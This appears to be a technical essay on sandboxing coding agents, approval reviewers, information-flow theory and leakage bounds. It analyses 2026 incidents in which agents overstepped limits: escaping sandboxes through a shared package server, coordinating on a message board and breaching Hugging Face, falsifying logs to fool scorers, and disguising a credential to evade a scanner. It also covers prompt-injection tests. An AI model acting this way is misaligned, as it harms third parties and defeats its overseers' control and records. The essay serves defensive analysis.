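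Many sensible policies also can't be written as permission rules. A permission rule can block a command or a folder, but "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers wrote in prose for Claude Code. An automated classifier matched only 16.6% of them to a built-in control, and human labels suggest the true share is lower.

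### Policies that users can't override

A company can take some of these decisions away from its developers. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* explains that administrators can forbid full access in Codex, forbid the setting under which Codex never asks for approval, and require Auto-review. If a developer's own settings conflict with the policy, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the developer. An administrator's command rules can forbid a command or require approval for it, but can't allow it, and the strictest matching rule applies. A company could therefore require approval for every push, whatever the developer has configured.

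Codex can download the policy from OpenAI's servers, but if the download fails and the developer's machine has no valid saved copy, Codex continues without that policy. Administrators who need a firmer guarantee can install the policy file on each machine.

Claude Code similarly distinguishes firm rules from instructions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that a deny rule blocks an action in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. If the developer only types "don't push" in the conversation, the reviewing model treats this as a reason to block pushes, but the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation.

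For Cowork, whose users may not understand shell commands, Anthropic argues that administrators should set a boundary that is always on and has no exceptions. This removes the risk of a bad approval, but a user with a legitimate need has to wait for an administrator to change the boundary.

### What Auto-review's figures measure

OpenAI introduced Auto-review in April 2026. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped to ask the user.

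The published percentages have different denominators:

| Result | Out of what |
|---|---|
| About 200 times fewer stops for a person | Stops under manual approval |
| 99.1% approved | Real boundary requests from OpenAI's staff, in a March 2026 sample that users had approved |
| 99.93% allowed to run | All actions, including those that stayed in the sandbox |
| 90.3% caught | Synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations |
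| 99.3% caught | Synthetic prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data |
| 90.2% caught | Synthetic prompt injections of all kinds, including deletion and tampering |

The approval rate measures convenience. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100%, and users' past approvals are a weak standard because people approve dangerous commands too. The last three rows measure safety, but only on cases that OpenAI constructed or adapted. They don't show how many of the 713 approved requests were harmful, because the total number of harmful requests is unknown. OpenAI says most of the injections behind the drop from 99.3% to 90.2% were too minor to block, and that its researchers often agreed.

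Trębacz and colleagues report that people and automated tests found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and OpenAI doesn't expect this kind of system to provide guarantees. Auto-review also isn't meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check anything. OpenAI had released a newer version by early August 2026, so these figures may not describe the current one.

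### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, checks most shell commands, not just requests to go outside the sandbox, and it does this even when no sandbox is in use. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November it was the default starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, with a few exceptions.

Claude Code applies the user's rules first, then allows reading and most edits in the project folder. It sends the remaining actions to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block them. In the dependency job, the classifier's default policy allows the agent to install packages the project already lists, push to the repository and open the requested pull request. It blocks a pull request to a different repository unless the developer has named that repository. A team can add a rule that requires a person to approve each push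 when prompted.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something, and removes the results because they may contain an attacker's text. This leaves the classifier with less context. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it. Auto-review receives both the explanations and the results, so it has more context but is also more exposed to manipulation.

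Anthropic's figure of about 83% comes from 52 real overeager actions by agents working for its employees, of which the classifier missed about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 91%. Anthropic could have caught more by accepting more false alarms. A fast first check missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Running a slower second check on flagged actions cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

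In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully.

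Few people seem to review requests that carefully. When Anthropic gave auto mode the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of them and the testers blocked 13.6%. These commands were clearly dangerous, so they were easier to catch than an overeager action that looks like sensible problem-solving.

In prompt-injection tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. Auto-review reduced the attack success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The newer version of Auto-review might do better.

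Auto mode did much worse in an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, such as vague instructions to clean up branches or cancel jobs. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that 115 of the 142 actions judged unsafe went ahead. Some of these never reached the classifier, which missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did receive. Another model made most of the safety judgments, and the test used an older Claude model, but the result fits Anthropic's finding that judging consent is the hard part.

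Ambiguous instructions cause problems before any reviewer gets involved. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 2,208 versions of routine instructions, many of them vague, with approvals turned off. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. If a user asks an agent to remove "the old one" and several things fit, a reviewer can't tell from the request alone which one the user meant and would have to ask.

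### Judging a command by its effects

Even a clear request may not show what a command will do, as with the malicious build script described earlier. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs each command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a snapshot of the sandbox and runs the command with the network off. It then gives a reviewing model a short report of the files the command changed, the protected files it read and the connections it attempted. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the snapshot.

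Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with Claude Code's auto mode and in 6.9% when Caper replaced auto mode's classifier. Both setups used models from other companies, so the 62.7% figure doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it. The reports also reduced false alarms. Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8% of otherwise identical tasks with harmless tools when it didn't have the reports, and 1% when it did.

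Trial runs help less with effects outside the sandbox. A trial run can show that an install script read a password file and then tried to contact an unfamiliar server, but not what the server would have sent back or what the script would have done next. Hostile code might also do nothing harmful during the trial. Wu and colleagues didn't test Caper against attackers who adapt to it.

### Single actions and whole runs

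Approvals that are reasonable individually can add up to harm, much like the steps in Cordon's Slack example. Suppose our agent asks to read a neighbouring private project because the two share some settings. An hour later, it asks to contact a new server to fetch test data. Approving both requests would let the agent send the other project's code to that server.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that checking individual actions is no longer enough for agents that work alone for hours or days, and that a reviewer must also consider what outcome the whole sequence of actions is leading to. OpenAI reached this view after an internal model built for long tasks behaved in ways earlier tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the entire session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who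 can let it continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI then replayed a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in each replay, so the evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

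A monitor of this kind can't replace the check on each request, because it may need several steps before a pattern becomes clear, and one of those steps may already have sent data out. Auto-review receives some of the session's history, but it runs only when the agent asks to cross the boundary.

### How much each exception opens

OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Turning it on doesn't give the agent any new folder or network access. But each approval lets one action past the sandbox boundary, and the sandbox doesn't protect against an action the reviewer wrongly approves. The argument for accepting this risk is that if the sandbox allowed no exceptions, users might get frustrated and switch to full access.

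The scope of an exception matters, as does who grants it. In Claude Code's local sandbox, the agent can ask to contact a new server or to run a failed command outside the sandbox. For our developer, the first request would let the package manager reach one more server. The second would also let the new package's install script write to files outside the project and connect to any address. The developer could approve the server once or permanently, and a permanent approval would still apply to later jobs that don't need it.

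If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises users to adjust the boundary first, for example by adding a particular folder or a precise command rule. In Claude Code, a team can turn off the option to retry commands outside the sandbox and still let the agent request access to individual servers. The download in the dependency job needs only server access, which is the narrower exception.

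## What isolation can and cannot guarantee

Even a sandbox that never grants an exception has to release the finished work to the developer. With a perfect boundary, nothing observable from outside would depend on the secrets inside, and no hostile text that reached the agent would change the work that comes out. A useful coding agent can't fully have either property, but the theory behind them shows which secrets a given control protects.

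### Lampson's conditions for confinement

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure it can't pass the data to the program's owner or anyone else. The program may fail under these restrictions, as long as it can't leak the data. Lampson pointed out that a leak is harder to notice than a wrong answer because it usually leaves no evidence.

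The first condition is that the program keeps no memory between runs. Otherwise it could store one customer's data and reveal that data the next time the program's owner used it. A cloud agent roughly meets this condition when the provider deletes its machine, unless the product also saves notes for later sessions.

Lampson then considered *total isolation*, under which the program can't call any other program. This would prevent leaks, but it is impractical because even reading a file requires a call to the operating system. A weaker rule, *transitivity*, lets the program call another program if the customer either trusts that program or confines it too. An allowlist usually breaks this rule. In the dependency job, the agent calls a package server that the developer can't confine and has little reason to trust with private code.

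Lampson divided the ways out into three kinds of channel:

| Channel | Lampson's example | In the dependency job |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A file that the program writes and its owner reads later | A cache that another session can read |
| Legitimate | The bill for using the program | The pull request |
| Covert, meaning not intended for communication | The program's effect on the computer's speed | The time at which the pull request appears |

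Lampson thought operating systems could secure storage with fairly simple methods, once their designers had found all of it. The other two kinds of channel need two more conditions. *Masking* means that the customer determines everything the program puts into these channels. *Enforcement* means that the operating system makes the program's behaviour match the customer's specification, for example by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk reads.

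Masking works for a bill because the customer can calculate the charge from published prices, but it doesn't work for a pull request because a developer who needs an agent to write it can't specify its exact contents in advance.

Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously find every channel in even a moderately complex system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a recent case in Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not before running `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. It also looks up domain names, so instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent leak keys through those lookups.

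### Why a pull request breaks noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a precise definition of a perfect boundary, which they called *noninterference*. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. To check this, take any sequence of commands *w* and delete every command from the first group, *G*, which leaves the shorter sequence P_G(*w*). Each user *u* in the second group must see the same output either way:

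output to *u* after *w* = output to *u* after P_G(*w*)

For a sandbox, the same idea applies to secrets instead of commands. Suppose the agent does the same job twice, with the same public information but different private repositories. Noninterference requires outsiders to observe the same thing both times. Because language models usually choose their words partly at random, this means each possible observation must be as likely with one repository as with the other.

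The dependency job can't meet this requirement. If one repository uses a function that the new package version removed, the agent has to edit the code that calls it. If the other never uses that function, the agent may only need to change a version number. An agent that returned the same pull request for both would fail at least one job.

Whether a pull request leaks secret code to outsiders depends on who can read it. Colleagues who can already read the private repository learn no secret code from it, but a public pull request can reveal the code to anyone. Even when the pull request is private, the package server's operator can see which packages the agent downloads, and the choice of packages depends on the code.

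Many ordinary programs have the same problem. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) gives the example of a password checker. When it rejects a guess, it reveals that the guess is not the password.

Engineers can still control which dependencies they allow. *Information-flow control* labels data by how secret or trustworthy it is and restricts where it can go. Some versions track only copied data, so they miss leaks through an agent's choices. If an agent reads a secret and then edits one of two files depending on what it read, it reveals one bit without copying anything. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a form of noninterference for agent programs that covers such choices but not what an observer learns from whether the program finishes.

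Labels are hard to use with language models because nobody can reliably trace which parts of the input affected which parts of the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that the safe approach is to give the output every label from the input. Once our agent has read the private code and the public release notes, everything it writes counts as both secret and untrusted, so a strict rule would block a public pull request.

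Someone therefore has to authorise an exception, known as *declassification*. *Agent libOS* (2026) limits each exception to one release of specific content by one agent to one destination. This stops the agent from reusing the permission for something else, but it doesn't provide noninterference or control what the recipient does with the content.

### How much an output can reveal

Since a useful agent has to reveal something, the operator needs to know how much it could reveal. Smith starts with a secret's *vulnerability*, which is the probability that an attacker guesses it correctly in one try. Call the secret *H* and the output *L*, and suppose outsiders can distinguish at most *N* different outputs. For each output, the attacker picks the most likely secret, so the probability of a correct guess after seeing the output is:

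V(*H* | *L*) = the sum, over all outputs *l*, of the largest value of P(*l* | *h*) × P(*h*) for any secret *h*

P(*l* | *h*) can't be more than 1, and P(*h*) can't be more than V(*H*), the attacker's chance before seeing anything. The sum has at most *N* terms, so:

V(*H* | *L*) ≤ *N* × V(*H*)

Seeing the output multiplies the attacker's chance by at most *N*. Smith converts vulnerability into bits by taking −log₂ V, a measure called *min-entropy*. The leakage is the drop in min-entropy, so it can't exceed log₂ *N* bits. This limit holds whatever the attacker already knew and whether or not the agent behaves randomly.

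Suppose an operator allows three pull requests of 10,000 bytes each. A byte holds eight bits, so the limit is 3 × 10,000 × 8 = 240,000 bits. Allowing shorter pull requests would add less than one bit. The same calculation for other outputs gives:

| Output | Most it can leak | Room for 256-bit keys |
|---|---|---|
| One of eight labels | 3 bits | None |
| One of 40 package versions | 5.3 bits | None |
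| One message of exactly 100 bytes | 800 bits | 3 |
| Three pull requests of 10,000 bytes | 240,000 bits | 937 |
| One 64 MiB patch, the largest that Tracekit Box accepts by default | About 537 million bits | About 2.1 million |

These are upper limits, and a reviewer would probably notice a pull request full of random characters. But a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, and it looks much like the checksums that a dependency upgrade normally contains.

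Limiting the number of pull requests helps protect large secrets. If the company has 50 megabytes of source code, 30,000 bytes is only 0.06% of it. But even one pull request of 10,000 bytes has room for 312 keys, so the limit does almost nothing to protect a key.

Limiting an agent's output to one of eight labels protects a key well, because each choice reveals at most three bits. An attacker's chance of guessing a random 256-bit key rises from 1 in 2²⁵⁶ to at most 1 in 2²⁵³, which is still hopeless. But 86 such choices could reveal the whole key, and a single choice could reveal a yes-or-no secret, such as whether the company plans to buy a competitor.

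It is much better to keep small secrets out of the sandbox. If the GitHub token never enters the sandbox, the agent's output can't depend on the token's value, so the agent can't leak it however much it sends. This is the main advantage of the credential proxies described earlier. The source code can't be kept out this way, because the agent has to read it to do the job.

Smith chose this measure because the more common one, Shannon entropy, describes an average and can hide a serious risk. Suppose a program prints a random 256-bit key if the key's last three bits are zero, and otherwise prints 1. The program leaks only about 32 bits on average by the Shannon measure, even though the attacker gets the whole key one time in eight. The leak is about 253 bits by Smith's measure.

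### Making the output smaller

Splitting a job between two agents can limit how much information leaves over the network. *L3M* (2026) describes a private agent that can read a project but has no network access, and a research agent that has network access but can't read the project. The private agent sends the research agent a question, padded to exactly *k* bytes. Even if the research agent then visits thousands of websites, it can reveal at most 8*k* bits about the project, because the question is its only source of information about it.

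The limit holds only if the agents have no other link. Information can also pass through the number and timing of the questions, their length if it varies, and any files both agents can see. *L3M* provides the permissions needed to separate the agents but doesn't yet enforce a limit on the total leakage.

Trusted software can also replace the agent's output with something that carries less information. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies the same mathematics to a fixed filter at the boundary. A filter that can produce only *N* results lets through at most log₂ *N* bits, whatever the model writes. In the dependency job, the agent could choose one of the package's 40 published versions, and trusted software could write the pull request. This would limit the leak to 5.3 bits, but the agent couldn't repair any code that the upgrade broke.

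### Time as another channel

The number of possible outputs must include differences in timing. If outsiders can tell in which minute of an hour the agent chose one of the eight labels, they can distinguish 8 × 60 = 480 outcomes, which raises the limit from 3 bits to 8.9. The same timing information would add almost nothing to the 240,000 bits in the three pull requests, so timing matters most when the other outputs are very small.

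Programs can also communicate by affecting the speed of a computer they share. In Lampson's example, one program varies how much it calculates and how much it uses the disk, while another watches for changes in performance. Other activity on the computer makes the signal noisy, but Lampson noted that a suitable code can still get the message through, perhaps very slowly, however small the effect.

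In a 1975 response to Lampson, Steven Lipner discussed giving each program a virtual clock that depends only on that program's activity. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner wasn't sure this would work, because users can also tell the time outside the system. He concluded that closing covert channels seemed to slow the system unreasonably. Our developer could hide most of the timing information by releasing pull requests only at fixed times, but every finished job would have to wait for the next release.

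As a less demanding option, Lampson suggested accepting some leakage through covert channels and limiting how much they can carry. Sandlock's designers, Wang and Zheng, don't try to stop attacks through side channels such as timing. This seems reasonable for most coding work, since a hijacked agent can usually leak far more through its ordinary output.

A mathematical proof can also leave out timing. Goguen and Meseguer's model includes only the output that the system sends to its users, and they acknowledge that users may learn things in other ways. A system could therefore satisfy their definition and still leak information through timing, unless the person applying the model counted time as part of the output.

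### How far hostile text can shape the result

Integrity concerns how much hostile input can change the output that someone accepts, whereas confidentiality concerns how much the output reveals about a secret. *SPA* (2026) explains that confidentiality rules keep sensitive data away from unauthorised destinations, while integrity rules keep untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy input.

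With perfect integrity, nothing an attacker wrote in the release notes could change the pull request. But the agent has to respond to release notes and error messages to repair code that the upgrade breaks. The new package's code also becomes part of the product, even if the agent handles the upgrade correctly.

Counting the possible outcomes also gives an upper bound on a hostile input's influence. *L3M* describes an agent that sorts bug reports written by strangers without reading them. A program gives each report to a second agent, which has no network access, project files or other permissions, and asks whether the report describes a particular kind of bug. The program reduces the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear" and passes only that word to the first agent. A hostile report can take over the second agent completely, but it has at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the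 first.

An agent limited to a small set of answers can still give a wrong one, and a single wrong answer may cause serious harm. If the question is "Is this package safe to install?", a false "yes" is all an attacker needs to get a malicious package installed. Limiting the answers works better when every option is acceptable, such as when the agent chooses between package versions that the team has already checked.

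Most agents don't separate untrusted text this carefully. All four personal assistants that Pirch and colleagues examined put trusted and untrusted text into the same model context. Wang and Zheng point out that restricting one sandbox often can't solve the problem, because a single legitimate step may need private data, untrusted text and outside communication all at once. This is why Sandlock uses separate stages.

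Someone eventually has to decide to trust the agent's result. In information-flow control, treating untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose, such as by merging the agent's pull request, is called *endorsement*. A digital signature can help with this decision by showing who wrote a new package, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that it doesn't show the code is safe or correct.

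### What Tracekit Box guarantees

Tracekit Box shows what a real system can promise instead of noninterference. Ghosh gives five guarantees and assumes that an attacker controls everything inside the virtual machine. All five require a signer that the agent can't reach and a trustworthy host computer and operator. Each also depends on further assumptions:

| Guarantee | What else must be true | What can still go wrong |
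|---|---|---|
| The signer decides on every command started through Tracekit Box before it runs | Operators start commands only through Tracekit Box | An approved command can start other programs without a separate decision |
| Tracekit Box decides on every outgoing connection before it opens | The virtual machine has no other way out, and the proxy identifies destinations correctly | An approved server can receive private data or pass it on |
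| A protected key goes only to its chosen servers, in its chosen header | The operator chose suitable servers, and the proxy reads requests correctly | The agent can misuse what the key permits |
| Tracekit Box's apply command writes only file changes that the signer has allowed | Tracekit Box interprets the changes correctly, and the developer uses this command | An allowed change can contain harmful code that runs after the merge |
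| Verification detects any change to the signed record | Nobody else can use the signing key | The record can be genuine even if the work was harmful |

None of these guarantees keeps private data inside the sandbox, because Ghosh explicitly excludes from them the data an approved server receives. The source code can therefore leave through an approved server, even when a protected key can't.

The guarantees also depend on *complete mediation*, which requires every action that crosses the boundary to pass a check. Sandboxes that each meet their own rules can still be connected through a shared service that nobody checks. The software that isolates the virtual machine also has to work. Tracekit Box doesn't yet run Firecracker inside its *jailer*, an extra layer that would limit the damage if an attacker broke out of the virtual machine.

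Ghosh's tests provide some evidence that the system works as designed. All 13 checks passed in the run of 26 October 2026. They confirmed, among other things, that the virtual machine had no outside network interface, that the proxy refused an address used for cloud credentials, and that the signer blocked a command intended to shut it down. Each check tried one example of an attack or an ordinary operation, so they can't rule out an attack that nobody thought to include.

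Ghosh looked for less obvious problems by running 15 groups of tests with malformed input, and fixed the nine flaws they revealed, six of them in the network proxy. One flaw affected the filter that removes real keys from servers' replies. If a server had repeated a key in a reply with an unusual status code, the agent could have read the key. So the assumption that the proxy handles traffic correctly had been false, even though the design was sound.

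The signed record shows whether anyone changed an entry after the signer signed it, but not whether the entry was true when signed. In all the records Ghosh reports, the signer ran under the same user account as Tracekit Box, so another program on that account could have forged entries. Running the signer under a separate account would limit this ability to the host's administrator and whoever controls that account. A witness on another computer could also detect later attempts to rewrite the history. Neither measure would show whether a file the signer had allowed contained private code.

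## When the agent works against the boundary

No capable agent has yet tried to defeat Tracekit Box, but in 2026 agents got past limits that several AI developers and testers had set for them. The agents were trying to finish their tasks, and no outside attacker took part.

Most of these incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer tells a model to break into a practice system to measure how well it can attack computers. The agent usually proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a *flag*. The developer switches off safeguards that would block such work in a product, because they would make the model look less capable than it is, so the sandbox has to contain an agent that has been told to attack a system.

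### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had started in sandboxes without direct internet access. OpenAI gave each run its own container and let agents install software from an internal package server called Artifactory, which fetched packages from the internet. A company could reasonably choose the same setup for our dependency job, to avoid giving its agents direct access to public package servers.

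The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, the agent must use a particular weakness in a program to get the flag. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, and on an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

The trouble began two months earlier, during training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't reach. Another needed a missing protein database file and left a note on the package server asking whether anyone had it.

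| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8 | The agent with the spreadsheet tries to reach the internet through the package server, fails, and leaves a file there |
| May 12–13 | The agent with the missing database leaves its note, and others find such notes and add their own |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
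| June 26–27 | Agents gain administrator rights on the server. A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the evaluation needn't stop |
| July 4–6 | Heavy agent activity makes the server unavailable. OpenAI rebuilds it, which clears the message board |
| July 7–8 | Evaluations resume. Agents reach the internet again and build a new message board |
| July 10–13 | Agents find Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and break into the company's production systems |
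| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 19–21 | Agents take control of one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. An alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation, connect it to the break-in and disclose its involvement |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a base. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports no effect on OpenAI's customer data or products.

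Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed that OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. The staff who investigated the June alert had already traced the activity to agents using the package server as a message board. But the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or understand its importance. They thought the server had been compromised, so they blocked the known flaws and removed a shared credential. The rebuilt server was still open to every sandbox, and agents reached the internet through it within two days.

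### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour on behalf of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at the company. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

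Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The unreleased model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own task but would give the group information, which would have been too risky for an agent working alone.

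Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. A minority refused, and OpenAI quotes agents that left the board because they considered the activity unethical. It says some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI's account of the attack emphasises agents looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject flags obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the agents could have submitted the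 calculated flags, and the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, again to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found false command outputs in about 7% of the records, all of them small and obvious tests. OpenAI says no such attempt it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile fully. An operator who wants reliable logs should collect them where the agent can't write, as Tracekit Box does with its signer.

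The investigation has limits. The records were so long that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them. They found that it often made mistakes and adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, so the claims about them below are the company's own.

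### Tasks with no solution

Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness, according to Wijk and colleagues. An agent given one of these programs had no honest way to succeed, but OpenAI's models rarely gave up. The longer an agent could reason, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the board.

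Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one case OpenAI later found, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no control for setting it. The agent gained administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI also found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. In that run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

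### How isolated sandboxes became connected

OpenAI's sandboxes had no permitted connection to one another, but they could all use the same package server. If one sandbox can write to a service and another can read what it wrote, the first can send messages to the second, even if the rules forbid direct traffic between them. If 1,200 otherwise isolated sandboxes can all write to and read from one service, all 719,400 pairs can communicate.

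Fixing bugs in the server would not have closed this channel. The agents built their first message board with the credentials OpenAI had given them for installing packages. The July board also needed only permission to install packages because, as Wijk and colleagues explain, the server isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. Under Lampson's rule, a confined program may call only programs that are trusted or also confined, which would have ruled out this arrangement.

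A sandboxed agent that can make a service send requests can reach whatever that service can reach. On July 9, one agent took control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then used flaws in the package server to reach the internet through it, because the server had internet access for fetching packages.

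Agents can also harm other sandboxes through shared services. Agents replaced a trusted disk image in the server's cache with one they controlled, so any sandbox that requested the original might have run their code. OpenAI found no evidence that any sandbox did.

Such a server is hard to make read-only because a cache saves what its users request, so even an ordinary download can leave a trace that others can see. An operator could give each sandbox its own cache, but that uses more storage and bandwidth. The operator could instead fill a shared cache in advance and prevent requests from changing it, but then our agent couldn't install the new version of the package until someone had added it.

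Coding agents on the same team often share more than a package server. They may use the same repository, test database and issue tracker, and they need to write to some of these to do their jobs. The team can't remove every channel between them, but it can list the services that more than one sandbox can write to and decide which agents should be able to read each other's work. If one agent handles hostile text and another holds a powerful credential, they probably shouldn't share any writable services.

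### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI first required its research sandboxes to run in micro-virtual machines and denied them all outgoing network access. It then removed Artifactory from them. In its new design, separate network controls apply at the sandbox and at the cluster, so a single compromised service shouldn't open a path to the internet. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that high-risk sandboxes can still reach.

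OpenAI also changed how it supervises models. Before the incident, it had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. It now requires them for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If the monitors raise a severe alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

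OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors for its review. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June nobody stopped the run. The 30-minute rule addresses the failure to act more directly than a better monitor would.

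OpenAI is also changing how it trains models. It wants to reward them for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping, and to teach them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, was still on hold when it published its account on August 26.

### The NanoGPT pull request

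Another OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox without being instructed to attack. It was the internal long-task model whose behaviour led OpenAI to add whole-run monitoring. OpenAI was evaluating it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a significant improvement.

OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions, which say to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The sandbox blocked access to GitHub, so the model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in it, found one and opened the pull request. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

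The contest's instructions were genuine and harmless, but they had the same effect as a prompt injection because the agent put text it had read ahead of what its user had said. Our agent could face a similar conflict if the package's contributor guide included a request to report upgrade problems publicly, but the developer wanted the work kept private.

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced in another company's test. The contest may even have benefited, but if the pull request had contained private source code, closing it would not have undone the disclosure either.

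In a different task, the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a credential, so the model disguised the credential. It explained this in its comments to the user, so an attentive reader could have caught it.

OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember better also made them behave as intended for longer. After it restored limited access with the new safeguards, it saw no serious attempt to bypass them in the first several weeks. Its tests had still shown some lesser problems. In one test, the model tried to end every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out.

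### Tests that could reach real systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own evaluations for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three in 141,006 runs. In August, Anthropic identified a fourth in records that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. All four happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the agents didn't have to break out of anything.

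In the case with the most serious impact, the practice target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. The model recognised that the system was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

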